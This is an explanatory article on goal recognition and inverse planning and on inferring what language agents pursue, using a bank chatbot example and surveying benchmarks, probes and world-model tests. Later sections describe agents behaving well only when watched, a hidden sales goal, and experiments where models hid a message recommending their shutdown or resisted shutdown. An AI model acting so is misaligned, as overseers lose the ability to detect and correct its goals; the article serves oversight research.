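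Ramírez and Geffner tested the original method on six domains. In one, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With an optimal planner, the true word was always among those ranked most likely. On average, six words tied for first place when the observer saw 10% of the actions, and 1.13 when it saw all of them. But each recognition problem took 20 to 35 minutes on the hardware of the time. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found cut this to under a minute, but its estimates of plan costs were less accurate, and it missed the true word in about a quarter of problems even with every action observed.

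### Counting landmarks

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid the repeated planner calls. Their program extracts the landmarks of each candidate goal once, before watching the agent, and then counts how many the agent has reached. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, give a simple version that counts actions only:

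score(G, O) = (number of G's landmark actions that appear in O) / (number of G's landmark actions).

| Goal | Landmark actions | After verify-identity | After link-card as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | verify-identity, link-card, schedule-card-payment | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | none | undefined | undefined |
| C | verify-identity, raise-limit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Goal C leads after one observation, and goal A leads after two. C leads at first only because it has fewer landmarks, since the first action is equally necessary for both goals. B has no score because its two routes share no action.

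The full method of Pereira and colleagues counts facts instead of actions. To handle missing observations, when an observed action shows that the agent has reached one landmark, the program also counts the landmarks that must have come before it. In one of their examples, an agent is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, and the observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. Together with facts that were true at the start, this gives RED 6 of its 10 landmarks, BED 5 of 10 and SAD 5 of 11, so the program returns RED. A second version gives more weight to landmarks that few of the candidates share, so link-card would count for more than verify-identity.

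The scores for the rent example assume that the observer knows every landmark. Finding them all is easy in a model with 12 reachable states, but in general it is as hard as planning. The extraction algorithm that Pereira and colleagues use is fast because it ignores delete effects, but this also removes the side effect that distinguishes A from B. In the simplified rent model, pay-from-checking pays the rent without taking money out of checking. Goal A then has a one-step plan, so none of the three card actions is a landmark for it, and C stays ahead after both observations.

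A's only remaining landmarks are its two goal facts, rent-paid and funds-in-checking. Funds-in-checking is true from the start, so A would have half its landmarks before the chatbot did anything. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, found that leaving out landmarks that already hold in the initial state improves recognition. In the rent example, this removes A's initial advantage but cannot restore the lost card actions, so A and B would look identical even after the chatbot had paid by card.

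Pereira and colleagues recover some of the lost information with a separate check. Their program looks for facts that are true at the start and that some action can delete but no action can restore. Funds-in-checking is one of these facts. If the chatbot pays from checking, the observer can immediately rule out A, because its goal can no longer be achieved.

### Agents that plan badly

Ruling out A is correct if we want to know what the chatbot can still achieve, but it may be wrong if we want to know what the chatbot was trying to achieve. The cost-difference method also rules out A, because no plan for A contains pay-from-checking. It assigns posterior probabilities of 0 to A, 0.77 to B and 0.23 to C. If the chatbot meant to keep the money and paid from checking by mistake, the method would assign a probability of 0 to its actual goal.

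Bayesian inverse planning treats the agent's decision process as something to model in its own right. The observer writes down how an agent with a given goal would choose its actions, including how it might go wrong, and then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the actions to the goal. The simplest such agent is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use a common form of this assumption:

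P(a | s, g) = exp(−βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(−βQ(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′ available in s.

Here Q(s, a) is the lowest cost of any plan for goal g that starts with action a in state s, and β has much the same role as b did earlier. The likelihood of a sequence of actions is the product of these probabilities, one for each action.

In the initial state of the rent example, the chatbot can either pay from checking or verify the user. With β = 1, the probability of choosing verify-identity is 1 under goal A, 0.27 under B and 0.73 under C. The value for C is below 1 because a noisy agent could have paid the rent first and raised the limit afterwards. After this action, the posteriors are 0.50 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.37 for C. After link-card, they are 0.77, 0.06 and 0.17. The cost-difference method gives the same ranking, although it compares whole plans and this calculation uses the probability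 of the agent's choice at each step.

This kind of noise still doesn't explain the mistaken payment. Under goal A, Q is infinite for pay-from-checking, so that action's probability remains 0 however noisy the agent is. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models the error as arising in the agent's planning.

1. It draws a random search budget, which limits how many states it can examine.
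2. It searches for a plan within that budget, usually but not always examining the most promising states first.
3. If the budget runs out, it settles for a partial plan towards a state that looks close to the goal.
4. It carries out that plan, and plans again when it reaches the end or something unexpected happens.

An agent like this can reach a dead end while sincerely pursuing a goal. For example, one that ignored deletions when estimating distances could see pay-from-checking as a quick way to reach A.

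To infer a goal with this model, the program keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. Each new action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the weight of the others. The program extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it or departed from it, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal in advance.

Tan and colleagues tried this in a maze where each key opens one door and the agent wants one of three gems. In one run, the agent uses its only key on a door near the blue gem and gets stuck, because it needed to collect two more keys first. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. In another run, the agent turns back to fetch a key it had passed. A baseline that attributed errors to random actions continued to favour the wrong gem, because it treated turning back as another random error.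 Eight people judged ten such runs, and their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new method and 0.51 with the baseline. This pilot was small, and it measures agreement with people as well as skill at finding the goal. Three quarters of the way through a run, the new method ranked the true goal first in 74% of the maze problems and 87% of the problems in a computer-intrusion domain with 20 goals. The baseline scored higher, at 80% and 100%, but only because the experimenters had shown it in advance which states the agent would visit.

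A mistaken agent may also have planned well from a false belief. Inverse planning can infer the agent's beliefs together with its goal. The equations of Ying and colleagues allow for this, although in their experiment the observed player already knew where the hidden objects were. In the rent example, another hypothesis is that the chatbot wants A and believes that paying from checking leaves the balance intact. Under that hypothesis, pay-from-checking has a probability of 0.73, the same as under goal B. Because the action is equally likely under both, the observer's conclusion depends on how likely they thought the false belief was before seeing the action.

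### Letting a language model supply the hypotheses

All of these methods need candidate goals, and inverse planning also needs a probability for every action under every goal. Nobody has a model that can compute these probabilities for open-ended behaviour. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) obtain both the goals and the probabilities from a language model. The language model proposes hypotheses about what the agent wants and gives each a prior. At every step, it considers each hypothesis separately, reasoning about the situation from the agent's point of view to estimate how likely each available action would be. After the agent acts, conventional code uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis.

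In the first test, a person walks through several rooms to choose among a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. The person heads for the Japanese one, sees that it is closed and goes back to the Chinese one. The natural reading is that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. GPT-4o gave this reading, one of 20 hypotheses, a probability of 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. The hybrid gave it 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the hybrid's probability for this reading correctly fell to 0.3%.

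In a second study, with seven language models and ten routes, Gelpí and colleagues ran a version in which the language model also calculated the posterior. This made no difference for GPT-4o, whose gain came from considering each hypothesis separately. Several smaller models did much worse, so part of the benefit for them was that they no longer had to do the arithmetic. On the goal questions of MMToM-QA, the hybrid raised GPT-4's score from 34.0% to 67.5%, compared with 74.0% for people. The score rose from 2.7% to 80.4% on questions where the person's beliefs change along the way, but only from 42.7% to 46.6% on those where the person starts with a false belief.

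A language model asked about the rent example might well propose goal A without being given it, because its training text includes a great deal about people who don't want their accounts emptied. Pattison and Long's rules, which use only the structure of the planning model, would have missed it. But the likelihoods are now a language model's estimates rather than consequences of stated preconditions and costs, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct bad estimates. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a model trained on human text may propose stereotyped hypotheses about people.

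### Language models as recognisers

A simpler option is to give the language model the entire problem. Gusmão and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, because a planner has to construct a sequence of actions, while a recogniser only has to judge which goal fits an existing sequence. They gave four language models the PDDL domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, without examples or training. Each model had to score every goal so that the scores added up to 1, name the goal or goals with the top score, and then explain its reasoning. They used landmark counting as the comparison method.

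The test had 1,879 problems from four domains. Campus has only two candidate goals and short plans. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages. Dock-Worker Robots has plans of about 52 actions. Blocks World has 20 candidate goals on average and supplied more than half of the problems, so it strongly affects the overall results. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among the goals it named.

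| Actions observed | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

Landmark counting improves steadily as more actions are observed, and so does GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time, gets worse at first and then improves. GPT-4o starts and ends near 44% but does worse in between. Qwen 3.5-9B often returns no usable answer and reaches only 24.5% with every action observed.

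A recogniser can raise its accuracy by naming more goals. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report spread, the average number of goals named, and precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals named.

| | Spread at 10% | Spread at 100% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27.6% | 94.2% |
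| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 32.1% |

When few actions had been observed, much of GPT-OSS-20B's lead in accuracy came from naming about five of the 14 or 15 possible goals, and landmark counting was more precise. When all actions had been observed, GPT-OSS-20B was nearly as accurate as landmark counting and slightly more precise. GPT-5.4's accuracy dipped as its spread fell from 4.6 to 2.0, which suggests that it narrowed its answer before it had enough evidence.

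Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in their ability to integrate evidence, and that GPT-4o relies mostly on prior knowledge of such domains. The experiment's design makes this hard to establish. The models had to give their scores before their reasoning, so a model that works things out in its visible answer could not do so before scoring. The researchers chose this order to keep the explanation from influencing the scores, but they concede that they don't know whether GPT-4o would do better if it reasoned first. GPT-OSS-20B also produced six to nine times as many output tokens as GPT-5.4. The required answer was about the same length for both, so GPT-OSS-20B probably did most of its reasoning before it began to answer. Its lead may therefore reflect extra computation more than a better grasp of planning.

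The prompt also gave no indication that the observed sequence might be missing actions. Some models correctly detected that an action's preconditions didn't hold but drew the wrong conclusion. Qwen labeled one such sequence impossible and did not continue. GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same score for this reason, and on another problem it ignored the missing steps and continued.

Some errors were unrelated to gaps in the observed actions. GPT-5.4 worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks even after seeing every action. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, such as by claiming that no candidate mentioned a certain block when several did. It also tended to prefer the first goal listed. These are failures to track the state of the world through a series of actions, and a program that executes the actions in the planning model would not make them. Once most of the actions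 were visible, even GPT-OSS-20B had no clear advantage over landmark counting, which took less than five seconds per problem on an ordinary processor.

### Benchmarks built with one planner

The problems in this test came from a widely used collection. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in how researchers build such collections. A planner generates a plan for the hidden goal, and the benchmark shows the recogniser part of that plan. The planners behind the existing collections all use heuristic search and share its biases, so the benchmarks don't test whether a recogniser can identify the same goal when the agent takes another route.

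The rent example shows how this can inflate a score. For goal B, an optimal planner always returns pay-from-checking, so a benchmark built with that planner would never include an agent that uses the card when its only goal is to have the rent paid. A recogniser that treated every card payment as an attempt to protect the checking account would get a perfect score on A and B, but would be wrong about any agent that chose the card for another reason.

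Abdelwahed and colleagues used a planner to generate five different plans for each goal, deleted some of the actions at random, and counted how many of the five plans a landmark recogniser matched to the right goal. In one Blocks World case with half the actions visible, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans. They then calculated the share of the recogniser's chosen goals that were correct, counting a goal as correct only if the recogniser had identified it from enough of its plans.

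| Actions observed | Credit for one success in five | Credit only for five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the decline to planner bias in the older data. Part of it comes from the stricter standard, since five successes are harder to achieve than one even on unbiased problems. Their comparison with the old benchmark shows a smaller difference, and it uses a more lenient measure that also gives credit for every wrong goal the recogniser rejects. With 10% of actions observed, the recogniser scored 85% on the old data and between 76% and 89% on the new data, depending on how many of the five versions it had to get right. The results show more clearly that, when much of the behaviour is hidden, the recogniser's success depends heavily on which route the agent took and which steps the observer happened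 to see.

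## Inferring what a language agent is pursuing

Anyone who runs a language agent can log all of its tool calls, repeat a task hundreds of times and change the task between runs. People who observe humans or robots rarely have such good data.

1. List the candidate goals, including ones that nobody wants the agent to have. The rent example already has A (rent paid, funds kept), B (rent paid) and C (limit raised). A bank that earns money from cards might have trained its chatbot, on purpose or by accident, to sign customers up for them. That suggests a goal S, for sales: the rent is paid and a card is linked.
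2. Log each action together with the state in which the agent took it.
3. Score the goals. With the cost-difference method and the same settings as before, verify-identity and link-card leave A and S tied at 0.42, because every plan for either goal includes both actions. If the chatbot then schedules a card payment, A leads S by only two to one.
4. Change the environment so that the tied goals call for different actions. Suppose the customer has so much money that paying the rent from checking no longer empties the account. An agent with goal A can now finish in one step, while an agent with goal S still has to link a card. If the chatbot verifies the customer and links a card anyway, S rises to 0.66 and A drops to 0.08.

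Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, argue for the last step with the example of a model that resists being shut down in a test. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have adjusted the scenario until it misbehaved, and could have got almost any behaviour that way. Removing the threat of shutdown helps to tell these explanations apart. But if researchers tune the scenario with the threat in place and remove it only afterwards, misbehaviour will probably drop through regression to the mean, whatever the model's tendencies. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tuned their scenarios on randomly chosen variants.

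The scores are informative only if the agent's goal is on the list, its beliefs about the task match the planning model, and its actions follow from its beliefs and goal. Experiments on language agents give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid worlds to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. Its moves got worse as grids got larger or had more walls, as expected of a limited agent with the right goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. So the model was evidently heading for the square and not just following a habit such as going right.

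The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few non-optimal moves on these grids, but 75% of those were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths and a key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the paths would do so in about half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys often mean progress in games.

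This behaviour would mislead a recogniser whose list of candidate goals includes "fetch the key, then reach the square". Suppose the agent sets out along the path with the key. If its goal is only to reach the square, the other path would have been just as long, so the cost difference is 0 and the likelihood is one half. If its goal also includes the key, the other path would have required a detour, so the likelihood is higher and can approach 1. The recogniser therefore favours the key goal by up to two to one. The error is larger on the grids without a door. With b = 1, a four-step detour to the key has a likelihood of only 0.02 if the goal is just the square, so the recogniser would give the key goal a probability close to 1.

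Pooling the runs corrects the error, because an agent with the key among its goals would have fetched it far more often than 17% of the time. The model has a slight tendency to fetch keys, which neither goal describes. A recogniser without the key on its list would treat the detours as noise and identify the right goal, but its user would not learn about this tendency. Listing unwanted goals therefore makes it possible to detect them but also produces false alarms.

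A pull is easier to express as a weight than as a goal. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked language models what a speaker would say to someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. They assumed that the speaker chooses a phrase with probability proportional to exp(αU), where

U = ω₁ · informativeness + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · self-presentation.

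Self-presentation is the value of appearing to be a speaker who balances the other two in a certain way. The researchers inferred the weights ω from the models' choices, and the weights shifted in the expected direction when they prompted a model to be informative or kind. This method allows for an agent with several goals at once. But someone has to name the goals in advance and write a formula for each, so the method can't detect a motive that nobody thought of.

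### A wrong picture of the grid

An agent may also seem to want something else because it is mistaken about where things are. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that extracts information from a network's activations. Using activations recorded just before the model began to reason, the probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of the cells. The decoded map was imprecise, but on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two cells from their true positions.

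They then worked out which moves would have been optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that the agent was acting sensibly on a false belief, but some of the agreement must be luck, since on an open grid two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal. In mazes with a single route, where a lucky match is less likely, the figure was 37.4%. Over all moves, the decoded map also fitted the model's behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%), so the probe adds errors of its own.

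Agents make more mistakes when part of the grid is hidden. Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, and GPT-OSS-20B in this setting. Both retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Their reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned earlier ones. A recogniser would count each needless return as evidence for a goal in that direction. Most real tasks resemble the partly hidden grid, because an agent has to query a bank account or a website to learn its state.

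### From belief to action

An agent with the right beliefs may still act against them. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happened in 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world where the key does open a door. Probes provided an estimate q of the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. A form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from its choices, provided a value g(s) for each state s.

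Let T(s, a) be the state that action a leads to from s. The regret of an action is the value it gives up compared with the best available action:

ρ(s, a) = maxₐ′ g(T(s, a′)) − g(T(s, a)).

Averaging the regret over the states in q gives the expected regret Δ, which splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I. With E for the average under q, they are

R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

I = E[maxₐ′ g(T(s, a′))] − maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))].

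R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. I is the value of perfect information, the value the agent loses by having to choose without knowing the true state.

Suppose the chatbot assigns equal probability to the account holding plenty of money and holding only enough for the rent. Paying from checking is worth 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the card route is worth 8 in both. If the chatbot pays from checking, its regret is 0 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the average, Δ, is 4. The card route has an expected value of 8 and paying from checking has 5, so R is 3, and this is the only part of Δ that counts as acting against its own beliefs. Knowing the balance would have raised the expected value of the best choice from 8 to 9, so I is 1.

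Okcu and colleagues compared moves that they forced from the model straight after the prompt with moves that it made after reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs and values, even though the beliefs became harder to decode. The probe found the agent's exact cell in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and in 13.1% after. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the values have no natural unit and the researchers fitted them separately for the two conditions. A belief spread over more states can also lower R by itself, because averaging over those states makes the actions look more alike.

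The fitted values predicted the model's behaviour poorly. They predicted 29.2% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45.2% after, where guessing among the four possible moves would give 25%. In a separate grid of four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves correctly, and 96.0% when the researchers replaced them with a planner's optimal moves. The activations therefore contained enough information to work out a good route, but the model's choices did not follow a simple value function over that information. This is discouraging for audits that start from behaviour. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective a language model learned from training on human feedback, and notes that few people have used the technique for this purpose.

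In three cases, GPT-OSS-20B walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An observer who trusted the planning model would look for a goal that explains the move, but there isn't one.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Corrected beliefs explain few of these changes, since the accuracy of the model's reports about its surroundings changed in only 14 of 682 cases. When the reasoning stated a decision explicitly, the statement came a median of 523 tokens after the preferred move had settled. Someone who reads the reasoning to learn what the agent is about to do will therefore often find out late.

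Agents may also fail to make full use of their abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score),

where the achievable score is what the model would get if it used its abilities fully. They estimated it by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure the blocks as often as it liked with a noisy instrument. Most models took too few measurements, although they measured more carefully when estimating a height was the whole task. A chatbot that doesn't check the balance before paying may therefore care about the balance and simply have made too little effort. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Reasoning models kept inventing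 the environment's replies, so the researchers could not test them systematically.

Newer models may be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each of up to 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test a patient. For each case, they used some of the answers to infer a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, where chance is 50%. The predictions were much worse for weak models. For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave over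 90% of the full method's predictive power.

These were single decisions, in which errors couldn't build up over a chain of actions, so they don't show that the belief-action gap closes in long tasks. Okcu and colleagues measured the gap only in GPT-OSS-20B, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a larger model. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs vary between runs. In two models, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which sample of reasoning the model had started from. An observer therefore can't assume that a belief inferred from one run holds in the next.

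### Learning how an agent behaves under each goal

If a language agent plans poorly, an observer can infer its goal from a record of how it behaves instead of using a planner. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) collect demonstrations of an agent pursuing each candidate goal, mistakes included, and train one policy per goal to imitate them. When they observe part of a new run, they compare each policy's predicted actions with the real ones and infer the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared error. Suppose a woman always walks to the grocery shop through the park to the north, although going east first would be just as quick. If she sets out east one morning, her direction is evidence against the grocery shop when compared with a policy trained on her habits, but not when compared with a planner's routes.

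In a grid world with two goals, the demonstrator always took the same one of several equally short routes to each goal. After seeing 20% to 40% of a run, all versions of GRAIL identified the right goal every time, while a recogniser trained by reinforcement learning to assume optimal behaviour did no better than chance. Another test had six goals and a demonstrator that kept making pointless turns, with 30% of the run visible. The simplest version of GRAIL had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the reinforcement-learning recogniser. When the demonstrator moved optimally, that version scored lower than the recogniser, 0.79 against 0.87.

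To use this on a language agent, one would instruct the agent to pursue each goal in turn and record what it does. For GPT-OSS-20B, the policy for "reach the square" would then include an occasional trip to the key, so such a trip would count less against that goal. This would require a set of demonstrations and a training run for every goal, and probably new ones whenever the model or its tools change, since Elhadad and colleagues tested only environments with fixed rules. GRAIL also needs a complete list of goals. Another problem is that instructed demonstrations might not show how an agent pursues an unwanted goal. A bank can tell its chatbot to sell cards and record what it does, but a chatbot that had acquired this goal in training might go about it differently. Elhadad and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated grid walkers and a robot arm, and there appear to be no tests on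 language agents.

### Reading the goal from activations

Probes might find a goal that is missing from the observer's list of candidates. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B as it wrote programs with two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that pass information between positions in the text, whose combined output indicates what the model will do next. They inserted this output into a second run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way. When the output came from three tokens before the code for a sub-task began, the answer matched that sub-task at least 90% of the time. The model answers in ordinary language, so the observer doesn't need a list of candidates.

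The encoding also influences what the model does. When the researchers inserted it into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there about 87% of the time. In Okcu and colleagues' grid walker, however, adding a direction in activation space associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. This difference is why a goal that can be read from a model's activations needs a causal test before anyone relies on it.

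The method has so far worked best on sub-tasks that the prompt spells out. Given a few examples of an unstated rule, such as pairs of antonyms, it identified the rule correctly 36.2% of the time on average. In conversations, its descriptions did not always match the reply that followed. It also requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

### Designing tasks that reveal the goal early

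Goal recognition design changes the environment in advance so that an agent has to reveal its goal sooner. The usual measure is worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the largest number of steps an agent can take on an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. *Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a football player who either runs and blocks to defend or runs and kicks to attack. The run fits both goals, so the wcd is 1.

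In the rent example, A and C also have a wcd of 1, because optimal plans for both begin with verify-identity. The standard remedy of removing actions while keeping every goal achievable fails here, because neither goal is achievable without verify-identity. The bank could instead split the action into two, one for linking cards and one for raising limits, which would reduce the wcd to 0. Goals A and S have a wcd of 3, because the three steps of the card route are an optimal plan for both. If the account has plenty of money, the only step they can share is pay-from-checking, and the wcd falls to 1.

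These figures assume an optimal agent. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) replace that assumption with any model of the agent's behaviour, including a neural network trained on records of what people did. Calculating the wcd requires working out the agent's behaviour for every goal, and this must be repeated for every change the designer considers. The researchers therefore train a second network to predict the wcd and use it to search for good changes. In experiments with people, the redesigned environments made participants' goals easier to recognise. The method would suit language agents, since they can produce as many training runs as the designer will pay for, but it seems untested on them.

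Redesign has drawbacks, because removing actions restricts what the agent can do, and a split identity check means more work for a customer who wants both a card and a higher limit. The same techniques can also be used to hide goals. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes "goal privacy", in which the designer tries to keep an observer unsure of the agent's goal for as long as possible.

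### Agents that behave well because someone is watching

Suppose the chatbot pursues A when it believes that the bank is checking its logs, and S otherwise. It acts exactly like a chatbot that always pursues A in every run that it believes is watched. Both hypotheses give the observations from these runs the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, however many runs the observer has. Imitation learning doesn't help, because the demonstrations also come from watched runs. A design that reveals goals early doesn't help either, because the chatbot will reveal A.

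Only runs in which the agent believes that nobody is watching can separate the two. Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 language models in 11 office scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 factors independently, including whether the text implied that a human would review the model's actions, and collected more than 600,000 samples. Implied review was not among the factors with the largest effects, which were instructions to pursue a goal, a conflict between the model's goal and what people wanted, explicit instructions not to misbehave, and instructions to act independently or to consult people.

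That is mildly reassuring, but much of the misbehaviour was fairly harmless, and a model that recognises a scenario as a test may not believe that its actions will go unreviewed. Examining activations doesn't remove the difficulty either. The method of Sen Sharma and colleagues describes the operation the model is about to carry out, which in a watched run would be a step towards A.

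## Testing whether a language agent keeps track of the world

An observer works out the current state by replaying the agent's actions in a planning model. The agent works it out from its message history and may get a different answer. If the chatbot has lost track of a card it linked an hour ago, it may link the card again, and a goal recogniser will treat the repeated action as evidence about the chatbot's goal. Unlike probes, most of the tests below need only the agent's outputs.

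### Comparing histories

The simplest test checks whether each proposed action is executable in the true state, but it is too easy to pass. Verify-identity has no preconditions, so a chatbot that always proposed it would never fail, even if it knew nothing about the account. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

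They propose comparing pairs of histories by their continuations, the sequences of further actions that the model accepts. In their main experiment, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

The same-state test uses pairs of histories that end in the same state. The model should accept the same continuations after both. For example, the chatbot can verify the customer, then link a card and raise the limit in either order. Both histories end in {funds-in-checking, verified, card-linked, limit-raised}, where the chatbot can schedule a card payment. If the model accepts schedule-card-payment after only one of these histories, its picture of the account wrongly depends on the order of events. The score is the share of pairs that the model treats alike.

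The different-state test uses two histories that end in different states and looks for continuations that are possible after the first but not the second. For example, the chatbot can pay from checking after verify-identity, but not after verify-identity and pay-from-checking, because the money is gone. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. A chatbot that believes paying leaves the balance intact would accept another payment from checking after both histories, so its recall on this pair would be 0. The test can therefore detect a false belief that goal recognition could not distinguish from indifference to the money.

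In planning tasks, both tests can miss that an agent has lost track of a fact, because a continuation can reveal a fact only if some action requires it. No action in the rent example requires rent-paid or limit-raised, so continuations distinguish only six groups among the 12 reachable states. A chatbot that lost track of having paid the rent could pass both tests and then pay it again. Adding an action that requires the goal, rent-paid, such as confirming to the customer that the rent is paid, lets the tests detect this error.

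### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on turn-by-turn directions for trips across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three proposed a legal turn almost every time, and probes identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

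The researchers then added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. The last four columns give the share of valid routes when each turn had a 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% chance of replacement.

| Training routes | Same-state score | Different-state recall | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
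| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when the researchers inserted errors into true routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The random-walk model still handled detours well. In this study, models that were better at telling different states apart were more robust to detours, and a model could be robust while often failing to treat two histories that led to the same place as equivalent.

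Like the shortest routes, a bank's logs of routine payments can contain thousands of a chatbot's successes but no evidence of what it would do after a declined card. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, measured how much the choice of histories matters. They trained 24 chess models and had them play against opponents that made only legal moves. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent chose the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. The figure was 67% against random moves and 97% against an opponent that chose moves to provoke an error. All 24 models made illegal moves at least some of the time.

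### The same-state test on coding agents

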